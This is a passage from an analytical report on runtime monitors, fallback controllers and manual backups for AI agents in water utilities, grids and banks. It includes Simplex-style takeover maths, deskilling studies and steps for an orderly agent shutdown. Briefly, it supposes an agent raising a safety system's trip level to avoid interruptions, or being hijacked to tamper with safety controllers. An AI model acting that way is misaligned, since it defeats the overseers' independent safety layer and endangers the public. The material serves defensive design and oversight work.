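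The gap in performance between the agent and its fallback matters most. If the bank switched to the earlier model instead of the fixed rules, the attacker's gain would fall from £60,000 to £20,000 an hour. A better fallback would therefore reduce both the cost of a suspension and the chance that somebody provokes one.

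## Handing physical equipment to a simpler controller

When a water utility switches from an AI agent to a simpler fallback controller, water keeps flowing into the tank, so the switch has to come early enough for the fallback to keep the level within its limits. A bank that loses its fraud agent can avoid this problem by refusing a payment and leaving the money where it is. Engineers solved much of the handover problem for physical plants before AI agents existed, by building the plants in layers and calculating the last safe moment to switch.

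### The layers of a plant

A typical industrial plant has four layers of control. The examples in the table come from a hypothetical waterworks.

| Layer | What it does | What an AI agent might do there |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Forecasts demand and schedules the pumps | Write the schedule |
| Routine control | Starts and stops pumps and adjusts valves within seconds | Suggest settings, which the controller accepts only within fixed limits |
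| Operator alarms | Alert staff when a reading leaves its normal range | Summarise alarms, but not silence them |
| Independent safety system | Closes the tank's inlet at a dangerous level, using its own sensor and valve | Read its status, but change nothing |

Agents fit best in the planning layer, where a mistake usually takes minutes or hours to reach the equipment. The American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, describe a similar division in their joint principles for AI in operational technology. Predictive models typically work close to the equipment, while language models typically work in business systems, often on data exported from the plant. Some local controllers already run small pre-trained models, for instance to balance loads.

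The safety system protects the plant only if it can work when the other layers fail. Suppose routine control lets the tank get dangerously full once in ten years, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred when this happens. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows about once in a thousand years. But if an agent can change both the pump schedule and the level at which the safety system acts, one bad decision could defeat both layers, and overflows could become almost as frequent as the routine failures. Even an agent with no hostile intent might raise the safety limit if it was told to avoid interruptions and the safety system kept stopping the pumps.

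Attackers have already targeted this layer. In 2017 intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers, Triconex devices made by Schneider Electric. They installed malware, later named Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' instructions. A physical key switch should have blocked reprogramming, but staff had left it in the "program" position. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware. The plant shut down twice that summer, in June and August.

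Triton did not involve AI, but an agent with access to the same engineering computer could make the same changes, whether by mistake or because an attacker had hijacked it. Tampering with a safety system can also interrupt a service even when the system fails safely, as it did in Triton. A utility can reduce this risk by keeping the agent's network separate, sending safety data out through a one-way link and leaving the key switch locked.

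### Switching before it is too late

Runtime assurance methods check a controller's commands while it runs and override them when necessary. One well-known form, the Simplex architecture, pairs a simple backup controller with a more advanced one that performs well but that nobody can fully verify. A monitor watches the equipment and switches to the backup when necessary. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the architecture to about twenty years earlier.

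*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving vehicles, uses two regions to explain the method. The safe region contains every state the designer allows, such as every tank level up to 10 metres. The smaller recovery region inside it contains the states from which the backup can always keep the equipment safe. A tank at 9.99 metres and rising fast is within its limit but outside the recovery region if nothing can stop the inflow in time.

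Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, express this idea mathematically. Let *x* be the present state, *A* the set of allowed states, and φ(*s*; *x*) the state after the backup has been in control for a time *s*. The recovery region is then

*R* = { *x* : φ(*s*; *x*) is in *A* for every *s* ≥ 0 }

The monitor must switch to the simpler controller before the advanced one can take the equipment out of *R*. It cannot simulate forever, so it may simulate a limited period and check that the equipment ends in a state known to stay safe. For a car, that state could be parked at the roadside.

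The monitor can also block a single command while leaving the advanced controller in charge. Engineers call this shielding. If a pump-scheduling agent proposed draining a tank too far overnight, the monitor could reject that part of the plan. A bank does something similar when it withdraws one tool from an agent that repairs payments.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex for machines that use large AI models. They argue that the method separates capability from authority. The advanced controller may be as complicated as its designers like, but it controls the equipment only while the monitor's conditions hold. The backup can be less capable, and might only brake a car or make a drone hover. The paper is a research agenda, so it supports the design more with reasoning than with results from working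 infrastructure.

Military aviation offers stronger evidence that automatic takeover can work. Since 2014 some American F-16 fighters have carried a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case the advanced controller was a person, and engineers could predict the aircraft's path accurately, but predicting what an agent will do across a whole water network is much harder.

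The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore delayed the takeover until an alert pilot would already have reacted. If a utility's monitor keeps taking over from an agent that is working properly, staff may likewise raise the threshold for takeover or disable the monitor.

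### A tank with a 10-metre limit

Suppose an agent controls the filling of a tank with a limit of 10 metres. At most, the level can rise by 0.05 metres a minute. The backup needs 8 minutes to take over and close the inlet, and the water may keep rising during that time. If *h* is the present level, *r* the fastest possible rise, *F* the takeover time and *L* the limit, the monitor must switch when

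*h* + *r* × *F* ≥ *L*

During the takeover the level can rise by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 metres, so the switch must come at 9.6 metres. A monitor that checks the level only once a minute needs another 0.05 metres of margin and should switch at 9.55 metres.

This is the load-bearing test applied minute by minute. The time left before the water reaches the limit is *T* = (*L* − *h*) / *r*, which at 9.6 metres is 8 minutes, the same as *F*. If the switch also needed a person's approval, and that took 10 minutes, *F* would rise to 18 minutes and the switching level would fall to 9.1 metres. A faster backup lets the agent use more of the tank, up to 9.9 metres if the takeover takes 2 minutes.

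The calculation depends on the fastest possible rate of rise, not the usual one. If a closed valve elsewhere in the network doubled the rate to 0.1 metres a minute, a tank at 9.6 metres would reach its limit in 4 minutes and be at 10.4 metres by the time the backup had taken over. To allow for that, the monitor would have to switch at 9.2 metres.

The monitor also depends on its sensor. The next table keeps the original rate and assumes continuous checks.

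| Sensor fault | True level when the monitor switches | Level 8 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 m | 10.0 m |
| Reads 0.3 m too low | 9.9 m | 10.3 m, having passed the limit after 2 minutes |
| Reads 0.3 m too high | 9.3 m | 9.7 m, with 0.3 m of storage unused |
| Shows the level 5 minutes late | 9.85 m | 10.25 m |
| Stuck at 9.2 m | The monitor never switches | The tank passes its limit 16 minutes after the sensor sticks |

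If the utility knows its sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, it can switch at 9.5 metres. No fixed margin is enough for a stuck sensor. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking whether a reading is plausible and whether each component still sends a regular signal. For example, a tank with a floor area of 200 square metres and a net inflow of 10 cubic metres a minute should rise by half a metre in ten minutes. If the flow meters show that inflow but the level reading hasn't changed, the sensor has probably failed.

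The utility could also fit three sensors and use the middle reading, so that one bad sensor cannot mislead the monitor. Three sensors of the same type may still fail together, for example if dirt blocks them all. The independent safety system covers this case if it uses a different device, such as a float switch. A float at 9.8 metres would leave 4 minutes for its own valve to close, and it would work even if every electronic sensor read 9.2 metres.

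How the monitor should respond to a failed sensor depends on what the backup does. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a part it relies on has failed, because a manoeuvre based on false data could fly the aircraft into the ground. In the tank, the monitor should usually hand control to a backup that uses a different sensor. As with the restrictions on a payment agent, the monitor should hand control back only at a clearly safer level, such as 9 metres.

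### The joint principles for operational technology

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their principles with seven other agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The principles came out in December 2025, five months before the Five Eyes guidance on agents. They cover predictive models and language models as well as agents. They are voluntary, unlike the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

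The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before staff notice it. When AI changes the control logic, they want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

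Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies ask operators to decide in advance what should trigger the switch, such as performance falling below a minimum level. Operators should also negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features, and ask whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier. A pump-scheduling agent that needs the supplier's cloud would stop working whenever the connection failed.

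The agencies want AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". This goes further than the AI Act's description of fail-safe plans, which a system can satisfy by stopping safely. Operators should add the ways the AI could fail, and instructions for bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety procedures. The agencies also warn that false alarms from AI can cause needless downtime, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it.

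The principles give no takeover times, error rates or test results, so each utility has to work out its own version of the 9.6-metre calculation. Involving a person in every decision also conflicts with the speed of some equipment. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, suggest matching the form of oversight to the task:

- Full automation suits tasks such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, where people are too slow, provided that fixed safeguards surround the AI.
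- A person can supervise steady operation and override the system when necessary.
- A person must approve high-consequence actions, such as restoring service after an outage.
- In a crisis, people set the goals and limits, and the AI works only within them.

The scheme is a proposal and is not based on trials. Sharma and Pursiainen want a person to approve each important step in restoring service, which could slow a load-bearing agent when the utility may most need speed. They draw on two technical documents from international standards bodies, one on putting non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls and the other on transferring control in time.

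The electricity sector has little binding guidance of its own on AI agents. According to a post on the industry forum Energy Central, NERC's cyber-security standards for the North American grid contain nothing for or against AI because almost all of them were written before generative AI became important. A utility that gives an agent access to its control room must still meet the usual security requirements. NERC's most urgent recent notice about AI, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), concerns the electricity data centres use, not AI that helps run the grid.

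### From data-centre cooling to waterworks

Google's data centre cooling system is the best-known early example of AI controlling industrial equipment. In 2016 Google's DeepMind division reported that machine learning could cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At first the system only recommended settings to staff. In 2018 Google let it control the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the ones expected to save the most energy within safety limits. The site's ordinary control system checked each action again before carrying it out. Staff could leave AI mode at any time and return control to the conventional rules. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

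This design follows much of the Simplex approach, although the system was a set of predictive models rather than a language-model agent. Cooling also suits the approach because conventional rules can run the whole plant, though at a higher cost. Google and DeepMind later tested a related method with the equipment maker Trane in two commercial buildings, where it cut energy use by 9% and 13%.

South Korea's state water company, K-water, has since applied machine learning to a public service on a much larger scale. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, describes systems that control all eight stages of treatment, including chemical dosing and filtration, at 43 plants. Every one to five minutes, the systems analyse readings such as the water's cloudiness and temperature and adjust the valves and doses. They use separate models for conditions such as heavy rain and algae. Shin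 puts the savings at almost $6.8 million a year.

These systems are closer to Google's cooling controls than to language-model agents, but they may well be load-bearing. Before the AI was introduced, operators tested the water in a laboratory and consulted reference tables. They took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in quality. If the AI stopped during a storm, returning to that method would add at least half an hour to *F*. Shin's presentation describes no fallback. Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management* reports a 42% improvement in labour efficiency, which could make a manual fallback harder to staff if K-water has reduced or reassigned its operators.

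Aquatech reports a 19% cut in chemical use, while Shin reports 4% for the early development work at the Hwaseong plant. The software company MakinaRocks says in *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS 'Runway'* that plant operators have struggled to understand the AI's reasoning and trust its recommendations. MakinaRocks is adding a language model to explain the recommendations. That model would not control the plant, but a plausible but wrong explanation could persuade an operator to leave a faulty dose in place.

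American water utilities have used agents more cautiously. The American Water Works Association's *DC Water adds agents to its roster* (2026) describes agents at Washington's water utility that handle repetitive office work, such as contacting people on a list and following up. Stopping them would inconvenience staff but would not affect the water supply.

### Agents in the grid control room

California's grid operator, CAISO, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, has one of the clearest documented uses of agents in critical infrastructure. Each day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generating equipment out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* earlier described the work as a pilot. By summer 2026 the agents were in daily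 use, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the system.

Each night, one agent analyses more than 500 of the next day's outage requests in under eight minutes. A second answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third watches critical outages for new problems. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decisions, so the agents cannot switch off a power line.

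The agents could still become load-bearing. CAISO can return to its old method if the agents stop working, as long as it keeps enough analysts for 40 hours of work a day. If it kept only half that capacity, about 350 requests a day would wait for review. Khuhro reports how much time the agents save but not how often they miss a dangerous combination of outages. When the audience at an industry panel asked about missed events, the speakers recommended comparing the AI with established methods and keeping people involved.

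Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told the same panel that language models invent types of grid data and sometimes fail to follow instructions. Their design therefore has agents call conventional programs for the electrical calculations. An agent can also use such a program to test whether its recommendation would overload a line if another piece of equipment failed. This check works like a shield if a bad result automatically blocks the recommendation, so that the agent cannot ignore it.

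Other projects are also mainly advisory. Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a research assistant that runs several kinds of grid analysis when asked in ordinary language. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that operates control-room analysis tools and briefs staff. None of these accounts describes a language-model agent that directly controls the grid, so they provide little evidence about how well a simpler controller could take over from one.

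### Where the method weakens

Simplex works best when a simple action makes the equipment safe and keeps it safe. Closing the inlet prevents the tank from overflowing, but it does not keep customers supplied. If the 200-square-metre tank supplies 500 cubic metres an hour, its level falls by 2.5 metres an hour once the inlet closes, so it would drop from 10 metres to a minimum of 2 metres in just over three hours. For a load-bearing agent, the safe region therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and the backup has to reopen the inlet before the level falls too low. A basic level controller can keep the tank within both limits.

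No equally simple controller can run a national grid, because supply must match demand from moment to moment without overloading the power lines. A crude backup could disconnect customers to protect the equipment, but that would interrupt the service it was meant to maintain. A utility might instead divide the network into parts that simple controllers can manage, or keep its previous control software running in parallel.

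The recovery region is also hard to calculate for a large system. Hobbs and colleagues note that the usual methods do not generally work for complex systems with many variables, and may find a region much smaller than the true one. A network with 50 tanks has 10⁵⁰ combinations of levels even if the monitor rounds each level to one of ten values. If engineers can prove only a small region safe, the monitor will keep taking control away from the agent even when its actions are safe.

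Simulating the backup from the present state avoids mapping the whole region, but errors tend to grow the further ahead the simulation runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for mobile robots that chooses among several backup controllers and recalculates the safe region as conditions change. The robots stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe, and tests the idea on groups of robots and F-16 aircraft. A utility would still need an accurate model of its own network, and Zheng and colleagues warn that a monitor's reasoning can be correct but based on a wrong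 picture of the world. Surprises such as an unrecorded valve or a failure that spreads from the power grid are the hardest to include in that model.

A further problem arises when many sites switch to their backups at once. Suppose 300 waterworks use the same supplier's agent, and each runs a 1-megawatt pump. If the supplier fails and every backup immediately stops its pump, the grid loses 300 megawatts of demand. This disturbs the electricity supply that all the waterworks need, even though each one acted safely by its own rules.

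Data centres have caused this kind of disturbance. NERC (2026) found that they had disconnected unexpectedly from the eastern and Texas grids many times since 2022, and that planning studies had not predicted the losses. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in northern Virginia switched to back-up power after faults on a transmission line. A sudden loss of demand leaves too much generation on the grid. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes an event in which frequency and voltage rose and operators had to intervene. These disconnections were caused by large customers protecting their equipment, but failing AI controllers would have a similar effect on the grid.

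The waterworks could spread their switches over 30 minutes, which would reduce the change to about 10 megawatts a minute. Each tank would then need enough room for the water that flows in during the delay. With up to 30 extra minutes before the 8-minute takeover, the switching level in the example drops from 9.6 metres to 8.1. Utilities would have to agree on the delays with the grid operator, because no single site has information on how many others are about to switch.

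### Gartner's forecast

*Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (February 2026), from the research company Gartner, predicts such a shutdown by 2028 but gives no probability, data or past incident to support the date. In its main example, which is hypothetical, a predictive model misclassifies high demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. The full report is available only to Gartner's clients.

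The mechanism is plausible and does not require AI. In August 2003 a software fault disabled the alarms at an Ohio electricity company, and its staff did not notice that their power lines were failing. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An AI system with direct control over a network could cause harm in more ways than a failed alarm can. But the agents documented in grid control rooms mostly review requests and advise staff, so Gartner's scenario is less likely in the near term than its wording suggests.

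It will also be hard to judge whether the forecast comes true. Gartner does not say how long or widespread a shutdown would have to be, and its wording covers any kind of AI in a physical system. A faulty forecasting model that cut power to one region for ten minutes might count, although operators would learn little about agents from it.

Gartner recommends a secure kill switch or other override, a realistic simulation for testing changes, and monitoring with a way to reverse bad updates. Simulation could catch a misconfiguration before it reached the equipment, and monitoring could catch it soon after. A kill switch would help only if another controller was ready to take over.

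## Falling back on people, and testing that it works

If a bank or utility has no simpler controller or older model ready, people have to take over a suspended agent's work. The operator needs enough trained staff on duty, and the time it takes to call in more counts towards *F*, the time the fallback needs to start. Suppose a water company has to run 30 pumping stations by hand, and each needs a visit every six hours. If a crew can visit one station an hour, the company needs five crews at work around the clock, or 15 eight-hour crew shifts a day. Two crews could visit only 12 of the 30 stations every six hours.

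Staff also need access that does not pass through the agent. If fraud analysts read case files in a window that the agent fills, they will see an empty screen when the agent is suspended. They need their own logins, permission to hold and release payments, and a program that fetches the records directly. The bank should check regularly that these logins still work, because security teams tend to cancel unused accounts.

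Analysts must have current information about which alerts the agent has closed, which customers it has contacted and which payments it has left half-finished. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records, out of the agent's reach, and test that they can restore them. A copy from the previous night would preserve the account histories but not that morning's holds, so the bank also needs a running log that the agent cannot alter.

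Even with all this, staff will rarely match the agent's volume, so they need a rule for what to do first.

### Sixty analysts and 40,000 alerts

Suppose a bank's agents clear 40,000 fraud alerts a day, and the bank has 60 analysts who can each handle five alerts an hour for eight hours:

60 × 5 × 8 = 2,400 alerts a day

That is 6% of the total. The bank would need 1,000 analysts to clear every alert.

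If the analysts took alerts in order of arrival, they would cover about 6% of the money at risk. They can cover much more by ranking the alerts. In the next table, the expected loss is the chance that a payment is fraudulent multiplied by the amount the bank would lose. All the figures are invented.

| Type of alert | Alerts a day | Expected loss per alert | Total expected loss | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
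| Large transfer to a new payee | 800 | £500 | £400,000 | Analysts |
| Payment just after a login from a new device | 1,600 | £125 | £200,000 | Analysts |
| Other transfer | 7,600 | £25 | £190,000 | Fixed rules |
| Card payment | 30,000 | £7 | £210,000 | Fixed rules |

The analysts examine 6% of the alerts but cover £600,000 of the £1 million at risk, ten times as much as they would if they took the alerts in order of arrival. This assumes they catch every fraud they examine.

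The ranking also lets the bank promise a minimum service in advance, with a person examining every alert in the top two groups the same day. But that promise uses all 2,400 places and leaves no room for sickness or a busy payday. A safer promise would cover all the large transfers and as many new-device payments as time allows.

If the bank ranks payments by money alone, it can miss serious harm to customers. A family may be unable to buy food if the bank holds a £300 wage payment, while a company can often wait a day for £30,000. If the bank reserved 400 places for customers in hardship, it would examine 400 fewer new-device payments and cover £50,000 less of the expected loss.

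The ranking also has to work without the agent. The scoring model can still supply a fraud score and an amount for each payment, but it cannot identify a customer in hardship if only the agent read customers' messages. The bank would therefore need to record hardship on the account itself.

### Lost skill and attention

These numbers hold only if the analysts are still good at the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can, she argued, and leave people to take over when the automation fails. But operators who seldom run the plant by hand lose the skill, and they know less about its current state when they have to step in. People also struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators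 get less practice as the automation becomes more reliable, so those who supervise the most reliable systems may need the most training.

Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar case for critical infrastructure. In a crisis, stress and too much information narrow people's attention and make complex problems harder to handle. They recommend simulation training and exercises, though they offer an argument rather than measurements.

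Some of the few direct measurements come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. It was used in some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

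Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change significantly.

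The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed and that adjusting for known differences may not have removed the problem. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. But Zhou also mentions a way AI could have contributed: in another study, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used a detection tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal.

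A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
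|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The trial was fairly small, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. That range excludes a fall as large as the 31% estimated in the Polish study, but not a smaller one.

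The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people work without the tool. Suspending an agent without warning is closer to the Polish case, because the operator's staff relied on the agent the day before.

Neither study covers fraud analysts or control-room staff, and both tested image-detection tools rather than agents. The doctors also kept performing examinations. An analyst whose bank gives every alert to an agent may go a year without handling one and could lose more skill than either study measured.

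A modest loss of skill would matter in the capacity example. If the analysts handled four alerts an hour instead of five, they would clear 1,920 a day, and those alerts would account for £540,000 of the expected fraud loss. If they also caught 21% less fraud, the same relative fall as in the Polish study, they would prevent only about £427,000. No study has shown that fraud analysts would lose that much skill.

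### Whether the law requires a fallback without AI

Perez argues that existing continuity law does not require operators to be able to deliver their services without AI. The evidence is American: a rule on protecting health data, two NERC cyber-security standards and a handbook for bank examiners. These cover emergency operation, incident response and recovery, but none requires a service to continue without AI.

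The claim is weaker for rules that set a limit on disruption. A British bank has to stay within its impact tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, whatever the cause. Suppose its tolerance for payments is 24 hours and the supplier of its agents withdraws the model for a week. If that scenario is plausible, the bank must be able to make payments without those agents from the second day. Anthropic withdrew two models for almost three weeks in June 2026, so a bank would find it hard to call the scenario implausible. Australia's CPS 230 goes further by requiring financial firms to set a minimum service level during the interruption.

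Perez is still right in a narrower sense. These rules require a result and leave the method to the firm, so a bank could meet them with a second AI model and no manual fallback. The firm also chooses many of its own test scenarios and might never test for the loss of all its agents. The gap is wider for electricity and water, where the EU directives set no limit on an outage.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a duty to keep essential services going during an AI-related interruption. They would have to maintain only a minimum set by each sector's rules, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. The supervisor would need its own plan for acting without the systems it might order an operator to stop. Supervisors are adopting AI too. The Bank of England has given its staff AI assistants, and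 its Prudential Regulation Authority is exploring language models for supervisory work.

The new duty might give a British or Australian bank little more than a clearer scenario, but it would add much more for a water company that has no time limit to meet. Lawmakers would have to define "AI" carefully, because a broad definition might bar a bank from falling back on a ten-year-old fraud-scoring model, which could work better than 60 tired analysts. A more useful rule would exclude from the fallback only the suspended agent and anything that depends on the same model, supplier or login system.

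How the minimum is measured also matters. Banks required to examine 6% of alerts might pick the easiest 6%. In the example, a minimum based on expected loss or harm to customers would direct the analysts to the payments where they do the most good.

### What each kind of test can prove

The cheapest test is a desk exercise, in which managers talk through an invented failure and explain what they would do. They may discover that nobody on the night shift can order a suspension, or that two departments are counting on the same 60 analysts. They cannot find out this way whether the analysts' logins work or how long the handover takes.

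A live switchover answers those questions, because the operator suspends the agent and gives real work to the fallback. The bank can limit the risk by switching one part of the service, or cell, at a time. If it divides the 40,000 alerts evenly among ten cells, each cell receives about 167 an hour. Thirty-four analysts could take over one cell for an hour and clear every alert. The exercise would measure *F* and give the analysts practice, but it would not show how they cope when alerts far exceed their capacity.

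A few successful switchovers are also weak evidence that the fallback is reliable. After ten consecutive successes, the bank can be 95% confident only that the fallback fails less than about 26% of the time. The earlier availability calculation assumed that the fallback works in 99% of outages. The bank would need 299 consecutive successes to support that figure with the same confidence. That would take almost 25 years of monthly tests, or about 14 months of tests every weekday. Any major change to the system would make the older results less relevant.

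For a severe scenario, the bank combines problems that could plausibly occur together, such as the agents failing on payday while a third of the analysts are ill. The remaining 40 analysts could clear 1,600 alerts, covering £500,000 of the expected loss on a normal day and a smaller share on a busy one. The bank would normally run this test on copied data, because overloading the real service would harm customers. The result shows whether the plan stays within its limits under the stated assumptions, but is of little use for judging failures that the planners left out.

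Sector-wide exercises test what happens when many firms lose something at once. Britain's financial authorities and firms hold one called SIMEX, and NERC runs GridEx for North American electricity companies. Such exercises can reveal, for example, that ten banks expect to hire the same temporary analysts. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority with no regulatory force, gives two more reasons to look beyond single firms. Different direct suppliers may rely on the same models or login services, and defensive actions that protect one firm can spread disruption when many firms take them together. But participants in these exercises mostly respond to a simulated event, so a good performance does not prove that any one bank's fallback will start.

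The October 2023 outages at DBS and Citibank show why operators need to test the switch to a backup. A desk exercise would probably have missed the network misconfiguration that delayed DBS's recovery, but a full live switchover might have exposed it.

### Calls for AI stress tests in finance

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the committee had found that neither the Bank of England nor the FCA ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests.

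The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. She said the Bank was modelling how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets. It was also developing simulations with foreign authorities to study whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell together, and working to include AI scenarios in the financial sector's cyber and operational tests.

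Only the operational tests are likely to show whether a bank can work without its agents, and Breeden gave no date for them. She also mentioned two severe but plausible scenarios that a group of authorities and firms had already published. In both, attackers use new AI technology, so a bank could rehearse them without suspending any of its own agents.

Breeden argued for a measured pace on the grounds that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in ways that endangered the whole system. She expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. Her argument is reasonable for a market-wide stress test, which is expensive to design. It is weaker for tests inside a bank that already depends on an agent, because the bank may lose its experienced analysts long before agents endanger the whole system.

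The FCA restated its position on existing rules and pointed to its supervision, test environments and live testing, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach to AI* (2026). One of these services, described in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), gives firms data and computing power for AI experiments. It helps a firm introduce an agent safely, which is a different task from proving that the firm can manage without one.

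### The cost of keeping people ready

Suppose each of the 60 analysts costs the bank £60,000 a year, or £3.6 million in total. They prevent £600,000 of expected loss on each day that the agents are off, so a team that did nothing else would cover its cost if the agents were off for six days a year. An agent with 99.5% availability is off for about 44 hours a year, and the team would prevent about £1.1 million of losses in that time. On these figures, a bank that considered only fraud losses would not keep a dedicated team.

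A single long outage would change the result. If the agents were off for 19 days, about as long as Anthropic's two models were, the analysts would prevent £11.4 million of losses, which is more than three years of their pay. The calculation also leaves out harm to customers and the cost of breaching an availability duty.

In the meantime, the analysts could spend four days a week on complex cases and one day clearing ordinary alerts by hand. Keeping them ready would then cost about £720,000 a year, less than the losses they would prevent in 44 hours. The weekly practice would help preserve their skills, and comparing their decisions with the agents' could reveal errors by both. The bank would still need to be able to call all 60 back from other work at short notice.

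A failed switchover during a live test can interrupt the service, which is a good reason to start with one cell at a quiet hour. But a fallback that fails a small planned test would probably fail in an emergency too. An untested fallback may still work in a crisis, but the operator should not rely on it when deciding how much work to give the agent. Without a test, the operator does not know *F* and cannot tell whether it has time to switch the agent off. Once it has a test result, it should plan around that result. If the analysts cleared 1,920 alerts a day in their last live test, the bank should not promise its customers 2,400.

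## Finishing interrupted work and returning the agent to service

As Perez points out, a stopped agent leaves work for someone to close out. A payment agent may leave queued instructions, half-finished transfers, changed account records, and messages promising customers their money. If the fallback simply starts on the same payments, it may repeat some that the agent had already made.

Suppose the agent handles five ordinary transfers a second, averaging £200, and each takes 30 seconds from the first check to the final confirmation. At any moment, about 150 transfers, worth about £30,000 in total, are unfinished, and the bank has to account for all of them.

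### An orderly stop

1. **Refuse new work.** The bank sends incoming payments to the fallback, so the number of unfinished ones stops growing. It also suspends the agent's scheduled jobs, which could otherwise start hours later.
2. **List the open tasks.** Staff work from customers' orders and the bank's ledger as well as the agent's own notes, which may omit a task that it mishandled.
3. **Complete or cancel each task.** The fallback leaves these payments alone until someone has settled them.
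4. **Preserve the logs.** The bank also copies the agent's instructions and stored memory before anyone deletes its server.
5. **Reconcile the records.** Staff compare the bank's ledger with an independent source, such as the central bank's statement of the bank's account.
6. **Confirm that no copy of the agent still runs.**

This order suits an agent that stops for maintenance and can finish its own tasks. If the bank suspects a fault or an attack, it should first cancel the agent's logins and copy the logs, then have staff or a fixed program finish the work.

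Reconciliation requires records that the agent could not have written. *Response to Consultation* (2026), which DX Research Group sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, recommends checking an agent's complete record against the record of the market where it traded. The company ran about 3,500 trading agents with real money for 21 days and reports a 99.9% settlement rate for the valid transactions they submitted. If that rate held for all of their roughly 300,000 actions, about 300 would have needed follow-up even without an incident.

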